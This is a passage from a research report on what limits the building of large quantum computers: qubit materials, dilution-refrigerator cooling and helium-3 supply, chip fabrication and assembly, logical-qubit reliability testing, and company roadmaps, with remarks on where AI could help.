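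Ideas may be less scarce now, since Bland and colleagues already list several next steps, including quieter readout, purer silicon, protection against oxide and better junctions. An AI could help more by ranking these options and interpreting failed tests than by adding to the list. It would also have to question accepted views. Most groups avoid β-tantalum, but *Reproducible distributions of energy-relaxation times in superconducting qubits from broadband SWAP spectroscopy* (2026) cites a new paper by de Leon and others that reports β-tantalum transmons with quality factors approaching 10 million, about the average for the Princeton silicon qubits. The β form also grows without heating the substrate.

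Robots could make the films and devices more consistently. Chen and colleagues describe a robotic system for developing the patterned coating that defines the junctions. It cut the variation in junction resistance from about 7% to 2%, which makes qubit frequencies easier to predict and reduces the number of chips an experiment needs.

Other laboratories have connected AI directly to sputtering machines, which deposit thin films and are the usual tool for making tantalum films. In *An Automated Magnetron Sputtering Chamber for Ferroelectric Thin Film Deposition* (2026), an algorithm began guiding the choice of settings partway through a series of ten films, and the seventh film gave the best result. A person still loaded the samples. The system in *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) uses a robotic arm and could make up to five films in a row without help once a person had automated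 the transfer to the measuring instrument. Neither project involved qubits, and both could measure the target property soon after growing each film.

Sharing data could help make up for the small number of devices. Pham and colleagues cite a study that compared many junctions and found that the number of defects was related to the thickness of the aluminium and the size of its crystal grains. Researchers could use machine learning to look for more such patterns in records of every processing step from many laboratories, including unpublished records of failed devices. Laboratories would first have to agree on what to record, and companies would have to share details they may consider trade secrets.

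A quick test that predicts lifetime before anyone builds a qubit would save the most time. Resonators partly fill this role already because they need no junction, but they still have to be cold. Researchers are also studying measurements of the film itself, such as how much its electrical resistance falls on cooling. If AI found a combination of room-temperature measurements that reliably predicted T1, a laboratory could screen many films a day and cool only the best. Pham and colleagues list such a test among the field's main needs, but no broadly reliable one exists yet.

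## Engineering accounts: cryogenic cooling and helium-3

Superconducting qubits work only at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, however good their materials are. Laboratories can already buy a refrigerator that keeps a chip with a hundred or more qubits this cold. Google's design for a code-breaking machine has almost half a million qubits, and their cables and amplifiers bring in heat. The refrigerators also need helium-3, a rare gas that comes mainly from the radioactive decay of tritium.

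The low temperature is necessary because heat can push a qubit from 0 to 1. A 5-gigahertz qubit at 100 millikelvin (0.1 kelvin) would be in the 1 state about 8% of the time. At 20 millikelvin, it would be in that state about 0.0006% of the time.

### How a dilution refrigerator works

Pumping the vapour away from a liquid makes more of the liquid evaporate, which cools the rest. This method reaches about 1 kelvin with helium-4, the ordinary isotope, and about 0.3 kelvin with helium-3, which has one fewer neutron. Below that, too few atoms evaporate to carry away much heat. A dilution refrigerator instead cools by passing helium-3 into liquid helium-4. *Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Photonic Technologies* (Rubin, Norman and Radulaski, 2026) loosely compares this process to evaporation.

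Bluefors, a Finnish company that makes many of these machines, explains the cycle in *How Does a Dilution Refrigerator Work?*

1. A pulse-tube cooler, which works by compressing and expanding helium gas, cools the incoming helium-3 to about 3 kelvin.
2. The helium-3 passes through a narrow tube and then through heat exchangers, where colder helium on its way out cools it further.
3. It enters the mixing chamber, where the liquid has separated into two layers. Nearly pure helium-3 floats on helium-4 that contains about 6.6% helium-3. Atoms that cross from the upper layer to the lower one absorb heat from the chamber and from the metal plate that holds the qubits.
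4. The lower layer connects to a warmer vessel, the still, at about 1 kelvin. Helium-3 evaporates more easily than helium-4 and makes up about 90% of the vapour there.
5. Pumps outside the cold section draw off the vapour, and the system purifies it and sends it round again.

Most liquid mixtures separate completely if they get cold enough, but the lower layer here still holds about 6.6% helium-3 near absolute zero. Helium-3 atoms can therefore keep crossing into it, and the cooling continues.

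### Why cooling power falls with the square of temperature

Matthew Hollister of Fermilab, an American particle-physics laboratory, gives the standard formula in a 2023 *Problem Sheet*:

Q̇ = ṅ₃(96T² − 12T_ex²)

Here Q̇ is the heat removed in watts and ṅ₃ is the flow of helium-3 in moles per second. T is the temperature of the mixing chamber and T_ex is the temperature of the helium leaving the last heat exchanger, both in kelvin. The numbers 96 and 12 are in joules per mole per kelvin squared. Other sources round them differently. *Opening the low-background and high-spectral-resolution domain with the ATHENA large X-ray observatory* (2019) uses 95 and 11, which give the same answer when the two temperatures are equal.

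The squares appear because, at these temperatures, helium-3's heat capacity is proportional to T, so its heat content is proportional to T². A mole of helium-3 holds about 96T² joules in the lower layer but only 12T² in the upper one. When it crosses from the upper layer to the lower, it absorbs the difference from its surroundings.

With perfect heat exchangers, T_ex equals T and the formula becomes 84ṅ₃T². Quantum Design Oxford, an equipment supplier, cites a flow rate of around 0.002 moles per second. At that rate, the system would remove 1.7 milliwatts of heat at 100 millikelvin but only 67 microwatts at 20 millikelvin, 25 times less.

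Real machines remove less heat than the formula predicts. *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing*, a review by Croot, Nowrouzi and colleagues (2025), puts the cooling power of large commercial refrigerators at 20 to 30 microwatts at 20 millikelvin. Imperfect heat exchangers could explain the gap. If the helium arrived at 44 millikelvin instead of 20, the formula would give 30 microwatts, and at 57 millikelvin it would give zero.

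Heat exchangers also work less well at lower temperatures, because the resistance to heat passing between helium and metal, called Kapitza resistance, grows as 1/T³. By Hollister's figures, moving 100 microwatts across the boundary with a temperature difference of 1 millikelvin takes 2 square metres of surface at 100 millikelvin and 128 square metres at 25 millikelvin. Pumping the helium faster helps only if the heat exchangers grow too, and they soon become impractically large. Engineers usually add more dilution units instead.

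### Why the reference system stops at 144 qubits

A dilution refrigerator contains a stack of metal plates, each colder than the one above. Cables run from room temperature through plates at about 50, 4 and 1 kelvin, then through the cold plate at 100 to 200 millikelvin, and into the mixing chamber. Each plate can absorb a limited amount of heat, and the first to reach its limit determines how many qubits the refrigerator can hold.

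Shresthamali, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Thermal Scalability for Large-Scale Superconducting Quantum Systems*, calculated this limit for many combinations of parts. They counted three sources of heat:

- **Conduction.** Heat flows down every metal cable from the warmer plates.
- **Components.** Readout amplifiers give off heat, and so do attenuators, which weaken control signals to keep room-temperature noise away from the qubits. To deliver 79 picowatts to a qubit, the electronics have to send 79 microwatts, a million times as much. Nearly all of it turns into heat on the way.
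- **Electrical resistance.** The currents that tune the qubits' frequencies warm the cables.

The reference system is an older Bluefors refrigerator, the XLD400, with stainless-steel cables. Every qubit has one cable for gates and another for tuning, and each group of four qubits shares a readout line. The cold plate reaches its cooling limit first, at 144 qubits. It can absorb 200 microwatts, so each qubit adds about 1.4 microwatts of heat, most of it from the steel cables.

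The mixing chamber is the next stage to reach its cooling limit. Each qubit's tuning current of 0.57 milliamps releases about 49 nanowatts there as it passes through 0.15 ohms of steel cable. For 144 qubits, that adds up to 7 microwatts, more than a third of the 19 microwatts of cooling power available.

### How far better parts raise the limit

Bluefors's larger KIDE refrigerator has three dilution units. Its full cooling figures are not public, so Shresthamali and colleagues estimated some of them from a smaller refrigerator. Putting the reference system into a KIDE raises the limit to about 800 qubits. Replacing the steel cables with thin, flat ones that conduct less heat, some of them superconducting, raises it to about 1,300.

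| Refrigerator | Qubits and parts | Maximum qubits | First stage to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLD400 | Tunable qubits, steel cables | 144 | Cold plate |
| KIDE | Tunable qubits, steel cables | about 800 | Mixing chamber |
| KIDE | Tunable qubits, flat cables | about 1,300 | 4 K |
| KIDE | Fixed-frequency qubits, flat cables, ordinary amplifiers with copper wires | 776 | 4 K |
| KIDE | Fixed-frequency qubits, flat cables, low-power amplifiers with manganin wires | 4,688 | Mixing chamber |
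| Colossus (planned) | Tunable qubits, flat cables, ordinary amplifiers with copper wires | about 8,000 | Cold plate |

The two fixed-frequency rows come from a different set-up, in which the qubits need no tuning cables but the amplifiers have thicker copper power wires. Each amplifier needs three of these wires, and each wire carries about 7 milliwatts of heat into the 4-kelvin plate, nearly as much as the amplifier itself gives off. A newer amplifier gives off 40 times less heat but needs six wires, so switching to it while keeping copper wires would lower the limit from 776 qubits to 544. Using wires made of manganin, an alloy that conducts heat poorly, with the newer amplifier would raise the limit to 4,688.

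Optical fibres conduct far less heat than metal cables, and an earlier study estimated that they would let an XLD400 refrigerator support 3,000 qubits. When Shresthamali and colleagues included the amplifiers and their wires, the estimate fell to about 170.

Having more qubits share each line, known as multiplexing, could reduce the heat further. If each readout amplifier served eight qubits instead of four, half as many amplifiers would be needed. However, all eight signals would have to fit within the amplifier's frequency range, and the study did not model how far multiplexing could be extended.

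Another option is to put control electronics inside the refrigerator, so that fewer cables come from outside. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (Kawabata, 2026) describes a control chip at 4 kelvin that gave off 23 milliwatts per qubit, and another that gave off less than 2. A standard large refrigerator, the Bluefors XLD1000sl, removes about 2 watts at that temperature. Even with no other heat, it could support only about 87 qubits with the first chip, or about 1,000 with the second.

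Superconducting circuits produce much less heat. One circuit that shares a control signal among four qubits would give off an estimated 3.25 nanowatts per qubit. At that rate, 10,000 qubits would use about a third of the 90 microwatts of cooling available at KIDE's coldest stage. But the circuit performs only some of a full controller's functions and can disturb nearby qubits.

The routes to more than 10,000 qubits in one refrigerator are hypothetical. One would use signal cables made from a high-temperature superconductor, but so far these cables exist only as laboratory prototypes. A KIDE with them could hold about 12,000 tunable qubits, but would need at least 70% more cooling at 50 kelvin. Another route would use optical fibres and low-power amplifiers, and convert the light to microwaves at 4 kelvin.

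All these limits are optimistic because they leave no safety margin and ignore the space that cables take up. The larger ones also depend on an untested change to the readout circuit. Resistors at the mixing chamber absorb some of the power that drives the circuit's first amplifier. For 10,000 qubits, they would release 0.78 milliwatts of heat, almost nine times what a KIDE can remove there. The study therefore moves the resistors to the 4-kelvin plate, assuming that this does not let extra noise reach the qubits.

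### From one refrigerator to many

A KIDE with 4,688 qubits could hold only about 13 logical qubits in a distance-13 surface code. A code-breaking machine would therefore need many refrigerators. Kawabata assumes 10,000 qubits in each and estimates that an attack on RSA-2048 with 900,000 qubits would need about 90 refrigerators. With 4,688 qubits in each, it would need 192.

One very large refrigerator would avoid some of the connections between machines, but it has to fit through the building's doors and the floor has to support its weight. Croot and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that larger refrigerators cost less per unit of cooling power. They describe refrigerators joined by cold tunnels as an alternative. Researchers have linked qubits in separate refrigerators through a 30-metre cold connection. A large computer would need enough of these links, with high enough accuracy, for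 error correction to work across them.

Fermilab chose to build a large dilution refrigerator, since named Colossus. *A large millikelvin platform at Fermilab for quantum computing applications* (Hollister, Dhuley and Tatkowski, 2021) describes a machine with room for ten dilution units and a coldest plate 2 metres across. It should remove 200 to 300 microwatts of heat at 20 millikelvin. The team saved work by reusing a vacuum vessel from an earlier project and an industrial helium plant for the warmer stages. They expected the machine to be fully working by the end of 2023, but in 2026 Shresthamali and colleagues still described it as under development and relied on projected cooling powers.

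### Which limits come from physics

The T² law is a property of helium-3, so better design cannot change it. For a given flow, a dilution unit running continuously at 20 millikelvin can remove at most a twenty-fifth of the heat it could remove at 100 millikelvin. The 144-qubit limit came from a particular refrigerator and set of cables, so engineers can raise it by adding dilution units, using cables that carry less heat, or moving components to warmer plates, which have more cooling power.

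Cooling could also use less electricity. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 70 watts of power to move one watt of heat from about 4 kelvin to room temperature. Pulse tubes use about 1,500 watts, according to Croot and colleagues, while large helium plants use about 220. Half a million qubits in 107 KIDE refrigerators, with nine pulse tubes per refrigerator and each tube drawing 10 to 15 kilowatts, would need roughly 10 to 14 megawatts. That would be expensive, but data centres already use this much power.

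Rubin and colleagues note that large dilution refrigerators can need 24 hours to reach their lowest temperature. In some systems, liquid nitrogen can speed up the first part of the cooling. Larger machines have more metal to cool. The coldest plate of Colossus alone would weigh about 700 kilograms at its planned thickness. Even if an AI found a wiring fault in seconds, the team would still have to warm the refrigerator, repair the fault and wait for the refrigerator to cool again.

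### How much helium-3 there is

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, decays into helium-3 with a half-life of 12.3 years. Governments made most of the world's tritium for nuclear weapons. Savitsky's *As helium-3 runs scarce, researchers seek new ways to chill quantum computers* (*Science*, 2026) describes the gas's scarcity and high cost as a supply risk for quantum computing as it grows.

Estimates of helium-3 supply vary widely. Croot and colleagues say that world production was on the order of 10,000 litres a year for many years. *Helium-3 and Quantum Computing's Coldest Problem*, a consultant's article, cites a Lowy Institute estimate of 22,000 to 30,000 litres a year, against demand of 40,000 to 60,000. Stockpiles cover the difference. A litre of the gas weighs about 0.13 grams, so 10,000 litres weigh about 1.3 kilograms.

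About 5.5% of any stock of tritium decays into helium-3 each year, so producing 10,000 litres of helium-3 annually takes a stock of about 24 kilograms. A reactor could make more tritium, but an extra kilogram would yield only about 400 litres of helium-3 in its first year. Neither money nor better planning can shorten this delay, because tritium decays at a fixed rate.

A refrigerator needs little helium-3. Croot and colleagues give about 20 litres for each dilution unit, and the consultant's article gives about 40 litres for an XLD1000sl. Fermilab's design has 50 litres in each of up to ten circuits. The gas circulates in a closed loop, so apart from replacing leaked gas, the demand comes from filling new machines.

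One forecast puts quantum computing's future demand for helium-3 at 300 to 400 kilograms a year. The consultant's article calculates that 400 kilograms would fill about 80,000 new refrigerators annually, although only a few thousand exist worldwide. A supply of 22,000 litres a year would fill 550 XLD1000sl machines if nobody else used the gas, but neutron detectors for security account for about 80% of consumption.

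For very large computers, the supply of helium-3 could still be a serious constraint. IBM has shown that about 25 qubits per litre is possible, according to Croot and colleagues. At that rate, 100,000 qubits would take 4,000 litres. The amount depends heavily on the heat budget. If a KIDE refrigerator holds 120 litres, three times as much as an XLD1000sl, half a million qubits would need about 77,000 litres at 776 qubits per refrigerator, but only 13,000 litres at 4,688. Changing the amplifiers and their wires would therefore save more than twice the world's annual production of helium-3, even on the highest estimate of that production.

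Price is less of an obstacle than supply. At the bulk price of about $2,500 a litre, 13,000 litres would cost $32 million, though gas pure enough for refrigerators can cost over four times as much. A well-funded company could pay this, but might not find enough for sale in one year.

The American company Interlune plans to harvest helium-3 that the solar wind has deposited on the Moon, and Bluefors has agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres of it a year for delivery from 2028 to 2037. The full amount would roughly double the supply by Croot and colleagues' figure, or increase it by a third to a half by the Lowy Institute's. The agreement depends on a kind of mission that nobody has carried out. On Earth, a Canadian company extracts helium-3 from tritium that builds up in heavy-water power reactors, and Interlune also plans to separate the gas from ordinary helium.

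### Cooling with less helium-3

Magnetic cooling needs no helium-3. A strong magnetic field lines up the magnetic moments of the atoms in a special material, which warms it, and a cooler carries that heat away. Engineers then isolate the material and slowly reduce the field. As the moments become disordered again, the material absorbs heat from whatever it touches. A single stage has to stop cooling to recharge, but several stages can take turns to cool continuously.

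In early 2026, researchers demonstrated a four-stage magnetic cooler that stayed below 30 millikelvin and had enough wiring for a five-qubit processor, according to *Helium-3 and Quantum Computing's Coldest Problem*. The demonstration shows that magnetic cooling can reach almost the right temperature without helium-3, but not yet that it can remove the heat from thousands of qubits.

Savitsky also describes cooling with light-emitting diodes and with on-chip electronic coolers, which use superconducting traps. Even weak on-chip coolers could be useful, because they would cool only the parts that need it rather than a whole metal plate. Savitsky reports that dilution refrigerators remain essential today but future systems may combine several methods. A hybrid system could reduce the helium-3 needed per qubit without eliminating it.

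### Where AI could help with cooling

None of these accounts describes using AI to design or run a refrigerator. The heat budget is an ordinary calculation, and people chose which combinations of parts to test.

AI could do some of this work. Choosing amplifiers, wire materials and cable layouts is like searching for error-correcting codes, because a computer can score each combination quickly. The sixfold gain from changing amplifiers and wires together was easy to miss because the new amplifier made things worse with the old wires. An automatic search would have tried both changes at once.

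The results of such a search depend on how accurate its model is. Bornecrantz, Skog Brönnestam and colleagues (2026) wrote a model of a dilution refrigerator for *Modellering av utspädningskylare*, a bachelor's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, because, they say, no similar model was publicly available. It calculates how pump speed, pipe size and heat-exchanger resistance affect cooling, but assumes steady operation and no heat leaks. Shresthamali and colleagues treat the cooling power of each plate as fixed, although the plates in a real machine affect one another. Manufacturers have better data and could use AI on it, but engineers would still have to build the resulting designs and test them at low temperatures.

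AI can also reduce the need for cooling by improving other parts of the computer. Shresthamali and colleagues estimate that a KIDE might hold up to 19 logical qubits instead of 13 if machine learning made qubit readout more accurate. Better error-correcting codes could reduce the need for cooling far more. At 4,688 qubits per refrigerator, the Pinnacle design's 98,000 qubits would need 21 refrigerators, compared with 192 for the surface-code attack on RSA-2048. The figure of 21 assumes that Pinnacle's long-range connections would add no heat, which is unlikely.

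### Machines that avoid millikelvin refrigerators

A company can also avoid these limits by choosing different qubits. Neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines cool the atoms directly with lasers and need neither a dilution refrigerator nor helium-3. Photonic (light-based) computers need cold detectors, but these typically run at 1 to 4 kelvin, which ordinary helium-4 can provide. Silicon spin qubits, which store information in the spin of an electron, don't avoid the limits because they also work at millikelvin temperatures.

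Even if the helium-3 supply never grew, it would not limit the number of atoms in a neutral-atom machine. This is a strong argument against the claim that helium-3 will hold back quantum computing as a whole. The AI-assisted codes in Oratomic's design already make neutral-atom machines more attractive by reducing the number of atoms they need.

The main drawback of switching to atom-based machines is that they are slower. Waiting days instead of minutes may be acceptable for a chemistry calculation that someone runs once. A user who needs thousands of long calculations would have to buy many atom-based machines or use a faster kind of qubit, but the fast superconducting machines need helium-3. Atom-based machines also depend on lasers and other specialised parts that may be in short supply.

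## Industry evidence: making, assembling and testing large machines

A company with a cold refrigerator still has to make, wire and test the processor. A few companies have published how long parts of this cycle take and what has shortened them.

### From a design to a cold chip

IBM's *Building quantum computers with leading-edge semiconductor fab* describes how the company makes and tests a superconducting processor. Physicists and engineers agree on a design, and the fabrication team works out a repeatable process for making it. A factory in Albany, New York, then makes several kinds of silicon wafer. IBM finishes some of them at its own laboratory, which has special tools. Engineers stack and connect the chips, mount them in a dilution refrigerator and test them.

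IBM's laboratory used to process quantum wafers in two shifts, five days a week, while the Albany facility runs around the clock, seven days a week. The move to Albany at least halved the time needed to build each processor, according to a company announcement published by I-Connect007 as *IBM Introduces Next-Generation Quantum Processors and Breakthrough Software for Fault-Tolerant Computing*. If the old shifts lasted eight hours, the line ran for 80 hours a week, compared with 168 at Albany, so longer hours alone could explain most of the gain. NAND Research's *IBM Anderon Announcement* also credits automation and more tools. Engineers at Albany test wafers during production, so they can find defects before a chip is finished.

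Factories have delayed other companies too. IonQ's trapped-ion computers hold the ions above a chip. In 2025 the company waited more than six months for wafers, according to *I spent a decade waiting on quantum wafers*, a blog post by SkyWater, a chip manufacturer that IonQ has since acquired. Working directly with SkyWater cut IonQ's design cycle from nine months to two, according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Uses Investor Day to Detail Superion Roadmap*. IonQ also ran 12 times as many batches of wafers in six months as it had with its previous manufacturer.

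Changing the manufacturer shortened the cycle by more than three-quarters, while instant chip design would have shortened it by at most a third if the nine months included the wait for wafers. The change also made faster design more valuable, because a month of design is 11% of a nine-month cycle but half of a two-month one.

The assembled chips then have to cool. IBM (2026) announced in August that it had joined two refrigerator modules into one cold space, as a first step towards linking hundreds of chips. The pair took just under five days to get below 15 millikelvin, according to Revista Mercado's *IBM conectó y enfrió dos módulos criogénicos*. Every repair inside the cold space requires cooling it again, which takes a similar amount of time.

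Such repairs could become frequent in a large machine. If it had 100,000 refrigerated parts and each lasted 100 years on average, one would fail about every nine hours. Croot and colleagues note that nobody has failure-rate data for these parts at low temperatures. They suggest connectors that would let engineers take one refrigerator module out of service while the rest kept running.

### Five hundred qubits on one wafer

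Most processors use chips much smaller than a wafer. *Design and Operation of Wafer-Scale Packages Containing >500 Superconducting Qubits* (Kennedy, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a metal package that the British company Oxford Quantum Circuits built for a whole 3-inch wafer with 504 qubits.

Large packages have problems that small ones do not. Microwaves resonate in a metal box, and a box this wide resonates at frequencies that overlap the qubits' frequencies, which would let energy escape. To prevent this, the engineers ran metal pillars through holes in the wafer. In simulations, the pillars raised the lowest resonance from 2.4 to about 12 gigahertz, well above the qubits' range. But aluminium shrinks more than the wafer as it cools, so near the edge the two move about 120 micrometres relative to each other. The holes have to be wide enough to keep the wafer from breaking the pillars.

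The team measured 105 of the 108 qubits in the wired part of the package. Their median T1 was 97 microseconds, and the package caused little of their energy loss. This is good evidence that a large package doesn't have to degrade its qubits. However, the package had no separate control line for each qubit, so it could be used to test qubits but not as a 500-qubit computer.

Test benches like this could shorten development because one cooldown gives results for many qubits. In a statistical analysis of their data, Kennedy and colleagues found that fewer than 20 qubits were enough to estimate the median lifetime to within 20%, with 90% confidence. Estimating the worst lifetime to within 20% took about half of the full sample, even with only 50% confidence. The worst qubits matter because they can create weak spots in an error-correcting code.

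Some waits may be useful. The team measured an unusually low qubit temperature after the wafer had been cold for about six months. The researchers think the wait may have helped, because strained materials release fewer bursts of vibration as months pass.

Yield, the share of parts that work, also matters more for larger chips. If each qubit has a 99.9% chance of working, a 500-qubit chip has a 61% chance of having no dead qubits. For a 10,000-qubit chip, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. A company can avoid this problem by making small chips, testing them and joining only the good ones, but the connections between chips must then be accurate enough for error correction. It could also use error-correcting codes that tolerate a few dead qubits.

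### Building with atoms

A neutral-atom machine uses atoms as its qubits, so no factory has to make them. Engineers build a vacuum chamber, usually heat it for days or weeks to drive gas out of its walls, and align the lasers that cool, hold and control the atoms. The machine loads atoms into its traps, takes a picture to check which traps are full, and moves atoms to fill the gaps. Engineers can often change the layout of the atoms by changing the pattern of light. But if they need more laser power or a wider lens, they have to obtain new parts and align them.

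Manuel Endres's group at Caltech used focused laser beams to trap 6,100 atoms, the largest array of qubits yet assembled. This suggests that trapping enough atoms may not be the hardest part of the 10,000-atom design. To compute with the array, the group would have to make chosen pairs of atoms interact accurately without disturbing the others, check the atoms repeatedly and replace any that escape. The 448-atom array that already computes is about a fourteenth of the size, and its gates are still too inaccurate for the 10,000-atom design.

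Atoms escape when stray gas hits them and during gates and readout. Suppose gas removes each atom after 20 minutes on average, and one in 10,000 readouts loses the atom. A machine with 10,000 atoms that reads half of them every millisecond would lose about eight atoms a second to gas and 500 a second to readout. With these assumed numbers, a better vacuum would barely reduce the losses, and the machine would need a fast supply of fresh atoms throughout a calculation lasting months.

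Mark Saffman asked for a test that runs a million rounds of error correction on a small array. At one millisecond per round, it would take only 17 minutes. It would show whether the machine can replace atoms while it computes, long before anyone builds the full design.

### Parts with few makers

*Building Quantum-Ready Infrastructure*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that lasers, optics and vacuum equipment will be the likeliest bottlenecks for atom and ion machines. It says supply chains will take years to prepare, but gives no delivery times for particular parts. It also warns that some suppliers may concentrate on faster-growing AI markets. The AI boom could therefore make some parts harder to buy even as AI improves the machines' designs.

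Croot and colleagues identify several weak points for superconducting machines besides helium-3. One is the supply of isolators and circulators, magnetic parts that control the direction of microwave signals. These parts take up so much room in the refrigerator that the researchers call shrinking them a top priority. Another is flat superconducting cable, which manufacturers still make largely to order. A third is the shortage of factories that can make other superconducting components.

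Few companies want to supply parts for quantum computers, because there are few customers and their requirements change so quickly that a product may soon be obsolete. Manufacturers normally test parts between −40 and 85°C and lack the equipment to test them near absolute zero. A new type of component typically needs several rounds of design, fabrication and testing, and testing in the cold makes each round longer. Shared test centres, such as those planned in Japan, could help small suppliers enter the market.

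Control electronics once cost about $50,000 per qubit, and custom designs have perhaps cut this tenfold. At $5,000 per qubit, half a million qubits would still need $2.5 billion of electronics. Croot and colleagues think specialised chips could lower the price much further, but designing them takes a large investment before there are many customers.

### Testing a very reliable qubit

Long calculations need logical qubits that fail about once in 10¹² cycles. A laboratory testing one such qubit would wait, on average, between days and decades to see a failure, depending on how long each cycle takes.

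Even after that wait, the laboratory has a 37% chance of having seen no failure. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than one in 10¹², it needs about 3 × 10¹² cycles without a failure.

| Logical qubits tested | Time per cycle | One expected failure | Failure-free time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 microsecond | 11.6 days | 35 days |
| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 17 minutes | 50 minutes |
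| 1 | 1 millisecond | 31.7 years | 95 years |
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 11.6 days | 35 days |

A machine with 1,000 logical qubits can test its own memory in little more time than a billion-cycle calculation takes. Testing is a problem earlier, when a company has only one or two logical qubits and must decide whether the design is good enough to justify building a thousand.

Testing in parallel also relies on logical qubits failing independently. A fault in a shared laser or power supply could affect all of them at once. If such a fault occurred once an hour on average, a 17-minute test would have only a 24% chance of catching it, however many qubits were tested.

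Laboratories have two main shortcuts. They can measure small codes, which fail often, and extend the trend to larger ones. They can also add errors deliberately, as Google did, and use the results to estimate the error rate without the added errors. Both methods are quick and work well if the large machine has the same kinds of faults as the test.

### The faults that shortcuts miss

Google's long repetition-code runs had a different kind of fault, a burst of errors about once an hour. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* reports six large bursts in 20 billion cycles, which took 5.5 hours of processor time. Between distances 5 and 11, the logical error rate fell 8.4-fold each time the distance rose by two. If that trend had continued, a distance-29 code would have failed about three million times less often than a distance-15 code, but the bursts kept the rate from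 falling that far.

Counting failures in a small code would not have revealed the bursts. At its measured error rate, Willow's distance-7 surface code would fail about four million times between bursts, so the extra failures would be too few to notice among the ordinary ones. Deliberately adding errors would not have helped either, because the researchers added a fault they already understood to every qubit, while a burst strikes many neighbouring qubits at once.

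Google has since found that radiation striking the chip is a probable cause. Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025) traced similar bursts to it in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*. An impact sends vibrations through the silicon that break up some of the paired electrons carrying the supercurrent. On earlier chips, the loose electrons crossed the qubits' junctions and absorbed energy from the qubits. The redesigned junctions mostly prevent this, but the electrons still lower the frequencies of nearby qubits by up to 3 megahertz for about a millisecond. A 1-megahertz shift turns a qubit's phase through a full circle in a microsecond.

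The researchers checked 60 qubits for lost energy and lost phase every 5 microseconds. This also revealed smaller bursts, so they did not have to wait an hour for each one and recorded 101 bursts in two hours. They then ran a repetition code beside a set of monitoring qubits for eight hours. Bursts of errors in the code coincided with bursts of phase errors in the monitoring qubits.

This led Kurilovich and colleagues to add control pulses that cancel slow frequency changes. When they deliberately shifted the qubits' frequencies by 1 megahertz, the pulses reduced the resulting rise in detection events from 17% to 2%. Bursts in the code became about a hundred times shorter but did not disappear. The same pulses may not work for other codes, and the researchers think further hardware changes, such as traps for the loose electrons, will be crucial.

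AI might have shortened this investigation. The three main experiments recorded only about 15 hours of data, but the results appeared roughly a year after the first report of the hourly bursts. Some of that time must have been spent deciding what to measure, interpreting the results and designing better pulses. The partial fix also needed no new chip. But someone first had to build a processor good enough for the bursts to stand out.

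In *Beyond NISQ*, Preskill expects other kinds of hardware to have unexplained rare faults too. These would take longer to find on slower machines. At one millisecond per cycle, a fault that occurred once in three billion cycles, as Google's bursts did, would appear about every 35 days, and recording six would take seven months.

### Roadmaps and deliveries

IBM publishes targets years ahead, so its roadmap gives some idea of how long hardware generations take. Its main processor for outside users is Nighthawk, and it plans an error-corrected machine, Starling, for 2029.

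| Year | IBM's earlier plan | Delivered or now planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Up to three linked chips, 360 qubits, 7,500 gates | One chip, 120 qubits, more than 7,500 operations |
| 2027 | Up to nine linked chips, 1,080 qubits, 10,000 gates | Two linked chips, 1,040 qubits, 10,000 operations (planned) |
| 2029 | Starling, 200 logical qubits, 100 million gates | Still planned for 2029 |

IBM met its 2026 target for operations on time in September, but with a third of the planned maximum number of qubits. Linking chips proved harder. Dotson reports that IBM connected two older Nighthawk chips with couplers that transferred quantum states with 99.4% accuracy. The target is 99.9%, so the error has to fall from 0.6% to 0.1%.

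Holwerda (2026) notes in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027* that IBM has cut the number of linked chips planned for 2027 from nine to two, while keeping the total number of qubits about the same. This reduces the number of connections between chips from eight, for nine chips in a row, to one. But each chip has to hold 520 qubits, more than four times as many as today, and larger chips are more likely to have a defect. The planned test of linking many chips will also have to come later.

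Starling should run 10,000 times as many gates as the system planned for 2027, which is possible only if error correction works across a large machine. IBM's record of yearly chips is therefore weak evidence of whether Starling will arrive on time. Google has gone longer between major generations of chips. It published its best-known result from Sycamore in 2019 and its first from Willow in 2024.

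IonQ's faster chip production has not yet led to a finished machine. The company sent six versions of its 256-qubit chip for fabrication in the first half of 2026 and has trapped ions in prototypes. It expects the first deliveries in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *IonQ ups 2026 outlook with SkyWater, launches Superion quantum platform*. IonQ has not published accuracy figures for the full system, according to eWeek's *IonQ Superion 256 Brings 256-Qubit Quantum Hardware to the Data Center*.

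### What could shorten a hardware generation

Spending has already greatly reduced factory time, but changing factories can be slow. IBM began discussing the move to Albany in 2021, and in November 2025 it announced Albany as its main site for quantum wafers. A company can buy more refrigerators faster than it can adapt a factory, as long as the supplier has them.

Parallel production lets a company try more designs in each generation. IBM now develops several designs at once, and IonQ's extra batches of wafers serve the same purpose. This helps most when engineers do not know which design will work.

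Robots could help most with assembly. Croot and colleagues assume about four signals per qubit in a superconducting machine, which would mean two million connections for half a million qubits. If a technician took one minute to make and check each connection, the job would take more than 16 working years. Robots could divide up that work, and cables with many lines in one connector would remove much of it, but neither would make the refrigerator cool faster.

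The companies do not credit AI for their gains. IBM credits semi-automated tools, and IonQ credits its work with SkyWater. Engineers may be using AI in design or analysis without announcing it, and a fixed yearly release schedule would hide any weeks AI saved. Better evidence would come from a company that kept the same factory and refrigerators, gave its engineers AI, and finished its next processor sooner.

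## Forecasts and surveys: when experts expect the machines, and whether they count on AI

Company roadmaps give dates for particular products. Security officials need to know when anyone will have a machine that can break encryption, so most published forecasts are about code-breaking. The best-known forecasts give no separate estimate for progress without AI, so it is hard to tell how much the forecasters expect AI to help.

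### A 39% chance within ten years

In TIME, Ostrovsky cited a 2025 survey that gave a 39% chance of a dangerous quantum computer within a decade. That figure is probably the midpoint of a range in Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. The 26 experts they surveyed gave an average chance of 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.

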